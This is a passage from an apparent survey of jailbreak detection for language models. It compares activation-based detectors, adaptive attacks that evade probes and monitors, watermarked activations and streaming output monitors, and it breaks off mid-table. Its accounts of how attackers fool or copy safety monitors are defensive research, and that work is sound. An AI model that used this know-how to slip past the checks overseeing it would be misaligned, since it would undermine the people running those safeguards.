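MTK isn't unusual in having such gaps. At the 5% budget, 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a recall below 20% on at least one family of 50 or more prompts. Leaving out SAA still leaves nine such combinations, eight of which involve Zulu.

The next table gives average recall over the twelve families, first at the 1% budget and then at 5%.

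| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12.5% / 57.0% | 17.4% / 74.2% | 16.0% / 60.8% | 36.9% / 55.4% |
| Linear probe | 36.3% / 70.5% | 41.6% / 68.3% | 28.6% / 50.6% | 18.8% / 40.3% |
| GradSafe | 22.0% / 69.7% | 20.0% / 64.6% | 17.8% / 35.0% | 21.3% / 41.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.9% / 48.8% | 1.2% / 8.5% | 0.8% / 9.4% | 26.8% / 52.9% |
| Perplexity filter | 17.1% / 25.2% | 16.0% / 23.3% | 12.3% / 21.3% | 8.5% / 12.1% |

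No internal detector catches even half of the jailbreaks at a 1% false-alarm rate. The detectors' ranking also depends on the false-alarm budget. On Llama 3 and Mistral, MTK leads at 5%, but the probe catches about twice as many jailbreaks as MTK at 1%. The probe is the simplest of the four detectors, and at 1% it is the best on three of the four models.

With a 1% false-alarm budget on Llama 2, the perplexity filter beats MTK, although its average AUROC is only 0.574, against 0.935 for MTK. The filter does poorly on jailbreaks written in fluent language, but even at this budget it catches every SAA prompt on three of the models.

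Low recall has different causes that need different fixes. HiddenDetect has an AUROC of 0.090 for SAA on Llama 3, so it nearly always scores those jailbreaks below harmless prompts, and no sensible threshold would help. MTK separates them well from harmless prompts, and on Llama 2 a somewhat looser threshold could catch them but would cause more false alarms.

Tehabsim and colleagues caution against reading their comparison as a ranking. They had to adapt GradSafe for every model except Llama 2, and they used a text-only adaptation of HiddenDetect. The thresholds were meant to give a 1% false-positive rate, but the actual rates ranged from 0.4% to 2.0%, or two to ten of the 500 test prompts. MTK had the highest rate, on Vicuna, which may explain part of its lead there.

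### Swapping the reference prompts

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, which introduced MTK, describes MTK's performance as consistent across different reference sets, but measures this only by AUROC. For example, with 800 to 1,600 references of each kind, the average AUROC over three jailbreak families stayed between 0.906 and 0.938.

Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK with about 50 random seeds. The seed determines the references, the test prompts and the anomaly detector's randomness. The average AUROC changed little across seeds, but recall for a single family could range from 0% to 100%, as it did for SAA on Mistral, where the median was 30.3%. SAA recall covered the same range when only the references changed. Still, the variation between reference sets wasn't consistently larger than the uncertainty from sampling the test prompts.

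The seeds in MTK's released configuration were favourable, ranking first by average AUROC on three models and second on Llama 2. The 100% recall on SAA for Mistral in the table above is clearly not typical. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about why these seeds did better.

To test whether particular references cause particular gaps, they replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful references with prompts built like SAA jailbreaks, none of which appeared in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful requests. They recalibrated each time to the 5% false-alarm budget and averaged the results over three reference sets. Each cell gives recall on SAA, then average recall on the other eleven families.

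| New references | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.2% / 78.5% | 43.8% / 47.2% | 1.1% / 56.3% |
| Ordinary harmful requests | 0.0% / 55.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 0.9% / 55.9% |
| Prompts built like SAA | 70.6% / 56.4% | 100% / 72.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% | 100% / 49.2% |

On Llama 3 and Vicuna, the new references closed the gap for SAA entirely but lowered recall on the other families by six or seven percentage points compared with the control. On Llama 2, they did not lower recall on the other families compared with the control. On Mistral, they slightly lowered recall on SAA and reduced it to almost zero on the other families. An operator who adds examples of a new jailbreak therefore has to retest the detector on all the old ones.

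The way MTK ranks references helps explain the improvement. At every layer, a prompt's average rank rises when harmful references are closer to it than its nearest harmless ones. On the three models where MTK misses SAA, SAA prompts look more harmless by this measure than ordinary harmless prompts, because fewer harmful references rank ahead of the harmless ones. The average rank can't fall below 5.5, so SAA prompts have little room to stand out by scoring lower. SAA-like references that are closer than any harmless one raise the rank, making the prompts easy to detect.

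MTK's reference set for Llama 2 contains three prompts with formatting errors, and they often rank close to SAA jailbreaks. Across 50 reference sets, the AUROC for SAA tended to be higher when a set contained more of these prompts (a rank correlation of 0.83). Replacing them with ordinary harmful requests lowered the AUROC. Part of MTK's apparent ability to rank SAA jailbreaks on Llama 2 therefore came from errors in its data.

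### Attacks detected and harm prevented

All four chat models date from 2023 or 2024 and have at most 8 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems. The attacks were published jailbreaks that had not been adapted to the detectors. When MTK's developers optimised GCG attacks against each detector, HiddenDetect caught 4% and GradSafe 12% on Llama 2, and neither caught any on Vicuna. MTK did much better in that test, but the thresholds came from 200 Dolly prompts, and a threshold strict enough for real users would probably have lowered MTK's recall too.

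Public chat logs are also only a rough substitute for an operator's own traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used WildChat to predict which of two GPT-5-series models would behave better in ChatGPT. The predictions were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Recall in these tests also counts attack prompts whether or not they would have led to harm. Tehabsim and colleagues tried to measure harm with automated judges but found the labels unreliable. Of 40 answers one judge labelled harmful, only three contained help that someone could act on. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports that an internal harmfulness score had an AUROC of 0.220 for telling successful jailbreaks from failed ones, so the successful ones usually scored lower.

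Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured this difference for several detectors. He wrote 647 harmful requests in three versions with the same intent, from indirect to blunt. Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones, counting a request as answered if any of eight attempts succeeded. These are reworded requests rather than elaborate jailbreaks. The table gives recall on the indirect versions, with every threshold set to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts.

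| Detector | Requests the model refused | Requests the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (guard model, 120B) | 63% | 55% |
| WildGuard (guard model) | 63% | 47% |
| Qwen3Guard (guard model) | 55% | 26% |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% |
| Llama Guard 3 (guard model) | 26% | 4% |

The internal detectors catch more of the requests the model refused than any guard model does. But they catch far fewer of the requests it answered than the two best guards do, and those are the ones that need a detector. This is probably because the internal detectors rely on the same signal as the model's own refusals. Along a harmfulness direction, the answered requests were only 1.2 to 1.5 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, while the refused ones were at least 3.1 above it. Latent Guard's threshold was between the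 two groups, at 2.1.

Combining detectors helped little. Karne flagged a request if either detector in a pair did, and held each pair to a joint false-positive rate of 1%. No pair did better than gpt-oss-safeguard alone on requests that the model answered once they were worded more softly.

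## Representation Trajectory Verification: a detector tested against attackers who know it

In nearly all the results so far, the attacker did not try to evade the detector. The table lists what an attacker who does try may know or have access to. Each level includes the ones above it.

| What the attacker has | What this allows | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Published jailbreaks | Sending known prompts unchanged | Any service; the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues |
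| The model's replies | Rewording a prompt after each refusal | Any hosted model |
| A similar model and a description of the detection method | Building a stand-in for the detector and practising on it in private | Hosted models with openly released weights or close relatives |
| The detector's decisions or scores | Checking each draft against the real detector | Services that visibly block flagged prompts |
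| The exact weights and the detector itself | Computing the score of any draft | Openly released models with a published detector |

Most attackers of a closed, hosted model see only its replies and perhaps whether a request was blocked. But many providers host openly released models and describe their detection methods in public. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* that attackers can then practise on their own copies of the model, where the provider never sees the failed attempts.

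People who run an open model on their own computers can leave out the detector. The last level therefore matters mainly for companies that serve an open model behind a published detector, and for researchers who want to know the worst case.

### Must harmful activations look harmful?

Suppose an attacker has everything in the table. The central question is whether every activation pattern that leads to a harmful answer must also look harmful to a detector.

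One argument that jailbreaks must leave a trace in a model's activations is that the model's output depends on them. The activations can't be identical throughout when the model gives harmful instructions and when it gives a cake recipe. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found signals of jailbreaks in several model families and concluded that adversarial intent leaves stable signatures in the activations.

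The argument against relying on a given detector is that it may miss jailbreaks even though they change the model's activations. A linear probe reduces thousands of numbers to one, so very different activations can get the same score. The probe is also trained on a limited set of examples, and an attacker can search for prompts unlike them.

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey et al., 2024) found that probes that caught most ordinary jailbreaks could miss most or all attacks aimed at them. In May 2026, Derya and Sunar reported that attacks aimed at JBShield's detector succeeded up to 53.4% of the time on Llama-3-8B. In June, *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* reported that attacks aimed at earlier detectors, including HiddenDetect, both worked and escaped detection 74% of the time on average.

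*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested a linear probe at a middle layer of Vicuna, with the threshold set to block 1% of ordinary instructions. The probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an attacker who knew about it. The attacks succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 74% with no defence.

Attackers hardly needed to know about the probe, though. It blocked only 30 of another 700 prompts from attacks directed at other safeguards or at the undefended model, so much of the failure was ordinary distribution shift. On Llama 2, the probe blocked 48 of 100 attacks, but only one of those 48 requests had got a harmful answer when Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the model without the probe.

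Attackers have had to sacrifice more to evade other detectors. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) describes a trained monitor that never raised an alarm when attackers targeted it on three small models, but the attackers got the harmful behaviour they wanted only 7% of the time on one model and never on the other two. Evading this monitor apparently meant giving up most of the harmful output.

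MTK, the detector that ranks a prompt's neighbours at every layer, also did fairly well in its developers' own test. It caught an average of 85% of the prompts across 27 versions of an adaptive attack on Llama 2, and the developers report that at most 19% of attacks in any version both worked and escaped detection. However, the share reported for each version equals the attack success rate multiplied by the miss rate, which is correct only if success and evasion are unrelated. In one version, 38% of the attacks worked and MTK missed 48%, so the reported share is 18%, but the true share could be as high as 38%.

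The answer therefore seems to differ between detectors. A detector is hard to evade if it measures something the model needs in order to give a harmful answer. Derya and Sunar claim to have found such a signal.

### A fingerprint of 15 numbers

Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), the detector that Derya and Sunar propose, measures how similar a prompt's activations are to the refusal direction in several places at once. They built it for Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers. At layers 18, 25 and 32, they first compute a refusal direction $r_l$ by difference-in-means, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. For a new prompt $x$, RTV then computes

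$$F_{l,p}(x) = \cos\big(r_l,\; h_l^{(p)}(x)\big)$$

where $h_l^{(p)}(x)$ is the activation at layer $l$ and token $p$. It does this for the last five tokens at each of the three layers, which gives a fingerprint of 15 numbers.

Derya and Sunar included layer 18 because removing the refusal direction around that layer weakened the model's safety most. Layer 32 is the last layer, where signs of an attack became stronger, and layer 25 lies between the two. Reading several tokens helps because an attack that adds text to the end of a prompt has less influence on the tokens further back.

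The fingerprint reduces the 61,440 numbers in the activations at these 15 places to 15, which discards nearly all the information in them. But it also means RTV needs few examples, because a covariance matrix for 15 numbers has only 120 distinct entries to estimate, compared with about 8.4 million for a full activation.

RTV stores the mean and covariance of the fingerprints for the 100 harmless prompts, and separately for the 100 harmful ones. It then measures the new prompt's Mahalanobis distance to each group, which takes account of how the 15 numbers normally vary together, and keeps the smaller of the two:

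$$M(x) = \min\big(d_{\text{harmless}}(x),\; d_{\text{harmful}}(x)\big)$$

The detector flags the prompt if $M(x)$ exceeds a threshold, which Derya and Sunar set so that 5% of the calibration prompts score above it.

Suppose the fingerprint had only two numbers, one from layer 18 and one from layer 32. Harmless prompts average (0.2, 0.1) and harmful ones (−0.2, −0.4). In both groups, each number has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the two numbers are uncorrelated. A new prompt at (0.0, −0.1) is four standard deviations from the harmless average on both numbers, so its distance is √(16 + 16), or about 5.7. Its distance to the harmful average is √(16 + 36), or about 7.2. Its score is 5.7, so RTV would flag the prompt at a threshold of 3.

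A plain harmful prompt at (−0.25, −0.45) scores only 1.4 and passes. RTV is designed to flag prompts that resemble neither group, and it leaves ordinary harmful requests for the model to refuse. It therefore offers little protection when the model answers a request that looks like a plain harmful one.

### Good results on strange prompts

Derya and Sunar first tested RTV on 164 prompts from their attacks on JBShield, 100 harmless prompts and 100 plain harmful prompts. The median score was 7.1 for the attacks and 2.7 for each of the other groups. The AUROC was 0.9946. RTV caught all 164 attacks at a false-positive rate of 5% and 133 of them (81%) at 1%. The 81% figure is imprecise because a 1% rate means only two false alarms among the 200 non-attack prompts.

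These attacks targeted a different detector, so the 0.99 doesn't measure how well RTV resists an attacker who knows it. Derya and Sunar had also studied such prompts when they designed the fingerprint, so RTV's design benefited from jailbreaks even though its calibration needs none.

They also compared it with JBShield on nine published jailbreak families, using 50 prompts from each. The table gives the detection accuracy on Llama-3-8B.

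| Jailbreak family | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| IJP (collected from users) | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| GCG | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| SAA | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AutoDAN | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| PAIR | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| DrAttack | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Puzzler | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Zulu | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Base64 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

RTV's results are impressive because it had no calibration examples from any family, while JBShield had examples from every one. RTV did best on several families with an unusual form, such as encoded text, and worst on PAIR, whose prompts read like ordinary language. Derya and Sunar say the fingerprints of PAIR prompts are close to those of harmless prompts.

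With as few as 20 calibration prompts of each kind, RTV caught at least 97% of the attacks on JBShield, but with ten it caught only 79%. The harmless prompts for calibration and testing all came from Alpaca, a collection of tidy instructions. Derya and Sunar did not test RTV on real users' prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues found that, on such prompts, thresholds set using a curated collection often caused several times the intended number of false alarms.

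### Seven successes in a hundred

In the harder test, Derya and Sunar gave the attacker full access, including to the model's weights, the calibration data and the threshold. They tried two attacks on 100 prompts each. One succeeded 4% of the time and the other 7%, compared with up to 53.4% for the earlier attack on JBShield. With only 100 prompts, the true rate for the more successful attack could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%.

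The better attack took an average of 514.5 steps per prompt, 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield. Many of these steps came from failed attempts that used most or all of the 600 allowed. Successful attempts took 181 steps on average, less than five times as many as the average attack on JBShield. But an attacker can't be sure in advance which prompts will work. When the steps spent on failures are included, the attack needed about 100 times as many steps per success as the attack on JBShield.

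### Does evasion conflict with suppressing refusal?

Derya and Sunar attribute this result to a conflict between the attacker's two aims. They argue that the attacker must push the layer 18 activation away from the refusal direction to stop the model from refusing, but that a prompt needs positive similarity to this direction to look harmless.

This explanation is doubtful. The model normally answers harmless prompts, so making a prompt's activations more like those of harmless prompts should make refusal less likely. In the paper's measurements, harmless prompts mostly have positive similarity to the "refusal direction" and harmful ones have negative similarity, which suggests that this direction points towards answering. If so, the two aims largely agree.

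Derya and Sunar also report that the model complied with every prompt that evaded RTV, and see this as evidence that evasion is the difficult part. However, only 11 prompts evaded RTV, and the attacks overcame refusal about 95% of the time overall. Even if evasion and compliance were unrelated, there would be a 57% chance (0.95 to the power of 11) that the model complied with all 11.

A simpler explanation is that it's hard to control 15 numbers at three layers by choosing words. The attacks on JBShield produced similarities near zero at layer 18, but by layer 32 the activations had moved back towards those of harmful prompts. Checking several layers makes the attacker's job harder, as Derya and Sunar say. But if the difficulty is only practical, a better attack might overcome it.

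The 7% also needs independent confirmation. The printed formula for the attack on RTV doesn't match the description in the text. If the experiment followed the formula, the attack was weaker than intended and the true figure could be much higher. People who test their own defence also have less reason to keep looking for a better attack than people who want to break it. Derya and Sunar tried three methods in succession to break JBShield but report only two attacks on RTV, on a single model and with a limit of 600 steps.

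The adaptive tests also didn't cover attackers who can alter the token vectors directly, or adaptive attacks in fluent language. RTV missed 42% of the PAIR prompts, which weren't designed to evade it, so fluent rewording may evade it more easily than the attacks that succeeded 7% of the time.

### Retraining on caught attacks

An operator can also respond to attackers by updating the detector. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tested a classifier that retrained on its own labels for each week's prompts. It kept up with new jailbreaks without human labelling, which the paper attributes to how slowly jailbreaks were changing. An attacker who targets the detector could change tactics much faster.

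*Rapid Response* (2024) found that retraining a guard model on a few examples of a new jailbreak greatly reduced that jailbreak's success and also helped against variants. However, refusals of harmless WildChat prompts generally rose. Similarly, when Tehabsim and colleagues added examples of SAA jailbreaks to MTK, recall on other jailbreak families fell on some models.

Retraining on old attacks doesn't ensure that new ones will fail. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a 135-million-parameter model on stored attacks for three rounds. When they attacked it again, their success rate had risen to 53%.

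### Combining unlike detectors

The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) says that developers are combining safeguards so that the failure of one does less damage. This works best if the safeguards fail on different prompts. If two detectors let through shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the same attacks, and their failures have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that gets past both is

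$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If each lets 10% through and their failures are unrelated, only 1% gets past both. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 5.5%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this on Vicuna with seven safeguards, including two probes, a guard model and a filter for improbable text. They attacked four pairs, none of which included the guard model, and no pair did better than its stronger member. For example, two probes together let through 75% of the attacks, while the better one alone let through 73%. The six safeguards other than the guard model together let through 57%, compared with 65% for the best one alone and 47% predicted from the separate tests.

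Adding the guard model reduced attack success to 2%, but the guard alone reduced it to 3%. The guard was less reliable against a second attack family, where it let through 19% even though the attacker made only about a thirtieth as many attempts. The full set of safeguards refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with 8% for the model alone.

Combining safeguards can still help. Most of the safeguards in these results blocked hardly any attacks, so they had little to add. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining a probe with an external classifier helped because the two made different mistakes.

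### Keeping the detector secret

Hiding the detector's scores makes attacks harder because the attacker can't tell whether a revised prompt is closer to the threshold. But a visible block still reveals the detector's decision. A service can flag prompts silently instead, but then the harmful answer reaches the user unless something else stops it.

Keeping a probe secret also fails if attackers can build a good copy. Aremu and colleagues had attackers practise on a separately trained probe instead of the real one. At a 1% false-positive rate, the real probe missed 75% of harmful replies before this practice and 93% afterwards. Both probes had apparently learned much the same thing from the model.

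Their alternative, activation watermarking, makes the detector harder for an attacker to predict and copy. The provider generates a random direction from a secret key and fine-tunes the model so that its activations align with that direction when it writes a harmful reply. The detector measures the activations' average similarity to the secret direction over the reply. On Qwen2.5-7B, 37% of harmful replies escaped detection when the attackers had practised with a different key, compared with 79% and 85% for two guard models. Fine-tuning lowered scores on most of seven standard benchmarks, by at most 2.2 percentage points.

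The advantage is smaller than it appears from these figures. When attackers used the same jailbreak family without practising, 68% of harmful replies escaped the watermark detector. Practising on the wrong key made the attacks worse, so an attacker would do better without it. The highest evasion rates were 68% for the watermark detector, 93% for the ordinary probe, and 88% and 90% for the guard models. Aremu and colleagues didn't test attackers who could query the real detector.

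An attacker without the model's weights has a harder task. Attacks prepared on a Mistral model got harmful replies from an unmonitored Qwen model 12% to 32% of the time. With watermarking, between 0.2% and 13% of the attacks both got a harmful reply and escaped detection.

### Acting on repeated flags

A detector that often misses single prompts can still catch an attacker who needs many attempts. Suppose it flags 20% of attacks and 1% of harmless prompts, and the provider reviews any account with at least three flags in 20 prompts. If the flags are independent, the provider would review 79% of accounts that send 20 attacks but only about 0.1% of accounts that send 20 harmless prompts.

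Real flags aren't independent. A nurse or security researcher who often asks questions that resemble harmful ones might be flagged many times in a short period, while an attacker who finds a reliable prompt might never be flagged. The attacker can also open new accounts. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) noted this limit in a defence for other kinds of machine-learning model, which blocked users after a series of similar queries.

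Looking at several requests together may also help when someone splits a harmful task into parts that seem harmless. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, call defences that track requests over time a promising countermeasure. But *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) found that a monitor that added up signs of harm over a conversation caught only 12% of 2,526 successful jailbreaks, while flagging 15% of the other conversations. The individual requests looked too polite for the signs to add up. That test covered single conversations, so it doesn't show how well a provider could do with an account's whole history. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines the harder case where the requests come from accounts the provider can't connect.

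## Streaming monitors: stopping a harmful answer while it is being written

A detector that reads only the prompt has to predict how the model will respond, and some prompts contain too little information for that. In the Crescendo attacks that GradSafe missed, for example, most of the harmful content was in the model's replies. The model's answer can also show that an alarming prompt was harmless.

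In *FreoStream*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested guard models with and without access to the answer. When Qwen3Guard-Gen read only the prompt, four jailbreak families succeeded against GPT-4o 55.7% of the time on average. When it also read the finished answer, their average success rate fell to 30.3%, and wrongful refusals of harmless but sensitive requests fell from 26.2% to 17.1%. But the success rate of one family, WordGame, rose from 68.8% to 73.3%.

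An operator who checks only finished answers must either make users wait for the whole answer or show them the text as the model writes it, in which case they may read the harmful part before the operator withdraws it. A streaming monitor avoids this choice by scoring the text after every token and stopping the model if the score gets too high.

### One false alarm ends the answer

A streaming monitor has to judge each sentence before the rest of the answer is written, so it may flag a mention of an overdose that leads to advice on preventing one. It also has hundreds of chances to make a mistake in each answer. If it wrongly flags one harmless token in 1,000, its errors are independent, and a single flag ends the answer, it will stop 39% of harmless 500-token answers. To stop only 1% of them, it could wrongly flag no more than about one token in 50,000. Real errors tend to cluster, which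 reduces the number of answers stopped, but the monitor still needs a very low error rate.

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested an ordinary classifier on unfinished answers and found that it raised far more false alarms than on complete ones. The classifier, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on complete answers, wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless answers when it read them in full. When it judged the unfinished text after every token, it stopped 36.8% of the harmless answers, even with a rule that required ten flagged tokens.

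### Labelling where the harm begins

A monitor for unfinished answers should learn from examples that mark where the harm begins, but most datasets label only the whole answer. Labeling every token of a harmful answer as harmful teaches the monitor to flag innocent opening sentences, while labeling only the last token teaches it nothing about the earlier ones.

Li and colleagues built FineHarm, a dataset with finer labels, from about 29,000 answers. A language model split each answer into sentences and labelled every sentence as harmful or harmless. They discarded answers whose sentence labels contradicted the label for the whole answer. In each harmful sentence, they then marked the content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, as harmful. In "Then send the fake invoice to the victim", they would mark "send", "fake", "invoice" and "victim". About a third of the words in harmful answers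 received this label.

The grammatical rule is crude, since the word "invoice" isn't harmful by itself, but monitors trained on labels from two more elaborate methods did worse. The first method marked words that a safety-trained model and its uncensored version gave very different probabilities. The second had GPT-4o mini delete words until the answer became harmless, and marked the deleted words. The monitors reached macro-F1 scores of 0.899 and 0.928 respectively, compared with 0.979 for the grammatical rule. These scores measure decisions about whole answers, so they don't show whether the labels mark the right words.

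### The Streaming Content Monitor

The monitor that Li and colleagues trained on FineHarm is a separate language model, a version of Qwen2.5 with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. It reads only the text of the prompt and the answer, not the answering model's activations, so it can also guard a closed model. For every new token it computes a probability $c_t$ that the token is harmful. During training, a second component estimates the probability $c_{\text{answer}}$ that the whole answer is harmful. The training loss includes one term for each kind of label and a third that links the two predictions:

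$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{link}} = -\ln\big(1 - c_{\text{answer}} + c_{\text{answer}}\cdot \max_t c_t\big)$$

Suppose $c_{\text{answer}}$ is 0.9. If the highest token score is 0.2, the expression in brackets is 0.28 and the loss is 1.27. If the highest score is 0.9, the loss is only 0.09. The term therefore trains the monitor to flag at least one token in any answer that it scores as harmful overall. Flagging a token in an answer with a low $c_{\text{answer}}$ adds almost nothing to the loss, so the term does little to discourage it. The term should therefore raise both recall and false alarms, and it did for two of the three model sizes. At 7 billion parameters, recall rose from 92.4% to 97.2% and the false-positive rate from 0.7% to 2.3%.

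In use, the monitor stops an answer once $k$ tokens in total have exceeded the threshold. The main test used $k = 4$. Each table cell gives recall, then the false-positive rate.

| Parameters | Classifier on finished answers | Same classifier after every token | Streaming Content Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 94.5% / 3.2% | 90.6% / 12.4% | 95.2% / 3.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 98.3% / 1.9% | 98.7% / 20.8% | 98.0% / 2.1% |
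| 7 billion | 92.3% / 6.7% | 98.4% / 36.8% | 97.2% / 2.3% |

At the two smaller sizes, the monitor nearly matches a classifier that sees the finished answer. At 7 billion parameters, the monitor beats the classifier, but this lead is less meaningful because the 7-billion-parameter classifier did worse than the 1.5-billion-parameter classifier, which has the best results in the table.

The monitor stopped about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%. The average stopping point was 18% of the way through, or roughly 75 words, since harmful answers in FineHarm are about 416 words long.

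Some of this speed may come from the prompt. Harmful prompts produced all but 160 of the 12,837 harmful answers in FineHarm, so a monitor could do well by detecting a harmful prompt and an answer that doesn't begin with a refusal. This would still be useful, but less so against a jailbreak that disguises the request.

A larger $k$ causes fewer false alarms, but it misses more harmful answers and lets more harmful words through before the stop. As $k$ went from 1 to 10, precision rose from about 84% to 98%, while recall fell from about 99% to 91%. In a test set where 44% of the answers are harmful, these figures imply that the false-positive rate fell from about 15% to 1.5%.

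### Kelp: reading the answering model over time

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, avoid both the token labels and the separate model. Their monitor reads the answering model's own activations at a middle layer and adds 20 million trained parameters. It keeps a running summary of the risk, a vector $s$, and updates it at every token:

$$s_t = (1 - z_t)\odot s_{t-1} + z_t\odot \hat s_t$$

Here $\hat s_t$ is a new estimate based on the current activation and the previous summary, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $z_t$ contains learned weights between 0 and 1. If one entry of the summary is 0.2 and the new estimate is 0.8, a weight of 0.5 moves the entry to 0.5, while a weight of 0.1 moves it only to 0.26. The summary can therefore change quickly in response to clear evidence without changing as much for an ambiguous word. Kelp also extrapolates the latest change to anticipate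 rising risk, but in use it adds only 1/2,048 of that change, which can hardly affect the result.

To train Kelp from whole-answer labels, Li, Wu and colleagues assume that a harmful answer starts harmlessly and turns harmful later. They label the first ten tokens of every answer as harmless and give the last ten the label of the whole answer. For the tokens in between, the loss penalises every change in the harm score and adds a further penalty when the score falls. For example, the scores 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 receive a larger penalty than 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, because they change by 2.4 in total instead of 0.8 and fall once. The monitor has to find the switching point itself. The assumption seems reasonable, since a language model that looked for the first harmful word found it among the first ten tokens in only 1.25% of the samples.

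On prompts from WildGuardMix, this training greatly improved detection during streaming. When the same network learned only from the label at the last token, its F1 was 0.843 on finished answers but 0.509 when any flagged token could stop the answer, because nothing in its training had kept the token scores low in the middle of a harmless answer. With the full loss, its F1 was 0.846 on finished answers and 0.833 during streaming.

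These results come from StreamGuardBench, a benchmark in which ten open models wrote the answers, so that each monitor could be tested on the model it guards. With Qwen3-8B as the answering model, Kelp had a streaming F1 of 0.833, compared with 0.560 for the unmodified Llama Guard 3 and 0.888 for Llama Guard 3 fine-tuned on the benchmark's training data. On a second set of prompts, S-Eval, Kelp scored 0.924 and the fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 scored 0.793. A fine-tuned ShieldGemma 2 matched or slightly beat Kelp on finished answers, but Kelp did better in streaming on three of the four datasets. Much of Kelp's lead over standard guards comes from training on similar data, as it does for probes that read prompts.

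On FineHarm, Kelp caught 99.1% of the harmful answers and stopped 3.6% of the harmless ones, compared with 97.2% and 2.3% for the Streaming Content Monitor. Kelp is not clearly better, since it missed fewer harmful answers but stopped more harmless ones, but it used no token labels. The answers had been written by other models, so Kelp read the activations of a model that was processing text it had not generated.

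Kelp adds little delay. Qwen3-8B took 22.7 seconds to write 1,024 tokens without it and 23.1 seconds with it, an increase of 1.9%. Li, Wu and colleagues don't report how much of an answer the model writes before Kelp stops it. A service could reduce what users see before a stop by holding back the latest 20 tokens, which would delay the text by less than half a second at about 22 milliseconds per token. Kelp could then also check a little of the text after each word before the user sees that word.

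NExT-Guard (Fang, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) also needs no token labels, and its title describes it as training-free. *AERIC* (2026), a paper on another monitor, lists NExT-Guard and Kelp among methods that move towards streaming or internal signals, without specifying which of these NExT-Guard uses.

### Forecasting harm before it appears

The monitor in *AERIC* reads the answering model's activations and tries to predict harm. Its main component is a linear probe trained on FineHarm to recognise when harmful text will begin within a set number of tokens. A second probe looks for signs of a safe, supportive answer and lowers the score. A third measures whether the activations have moved away from those of the prompt in a direction typical of unsafe answers. The monitor then smooths the combined score $g_t$:

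$$m_t = 0.3\,g_t + 0.7\,m_{t-1}$$

If the score jumps from 0 to 10 for a single token, the smoothed score reaches only 3. After three such tokens in a row, it reaches 6.57, so a threshold of 6 would flag the three-token run but not the single spike. Anthropic's streaming probes also use smoothing, along with a training loss designed for it.

On two datasets of subtly harmful dialogue and advice, AERIC had AUROCs of 0.714 and 0.858 with Qwen3-8B. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate streaming guard with 4 billion parameters, had 0.683 and 0.822, and the confidence intervals overlap. The difference in running time is much clearer. For answers of up to 64 tokens, AERIC increased running time by 2.3% and Qwen3Guard-Stream by 79.4%. Running WildGuard on the growing text after every eight tokens increased it by 216.7%.

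AERIC's early stops are harder to interpret. On 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, it triggered on 64.4% within 64 tokens and withheld an average of 33 tokens per answer. Qwen3Guard-Stream triggered on only 10.6%. But AERIC's threshold was tuned for early stopping, allowing false alarms on up to 10% of safe examples, while the other guards used their standard settings. About nine in ten of AERIC's triggers came within the first eight tokens, when the model could hardly have written anything harmful. The monitor was probably reacting mostly to the prompt, so a detector that read only the prompt might have done about as well.

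FreoStream predicts how an answer will continue, mainly to avoid false alarms. It reads only text, and its developers used it to guard GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. A small streaming guard checks every token. If it flags one, a second version of the same guard writes a short prediction of the rest of the answer, reasons about the whole, and classifies it as safe or unsafe. The system blocks the answer only if both versions judge it unsafe. To train the second version, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise how partial answers might continue and used another model to remove summaries that didn't fit the real continuation.

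Every guard in the table has 0.6 billion parameters. For each answering model, the first figure is the average success rate across four jailbreak families, and the second is the share of harmless requests wrongly refused, averaged over four collections.

| Guard | What it checks | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | Finished answer | 30.3% / 17.1% | 16.3% / 15.7% |
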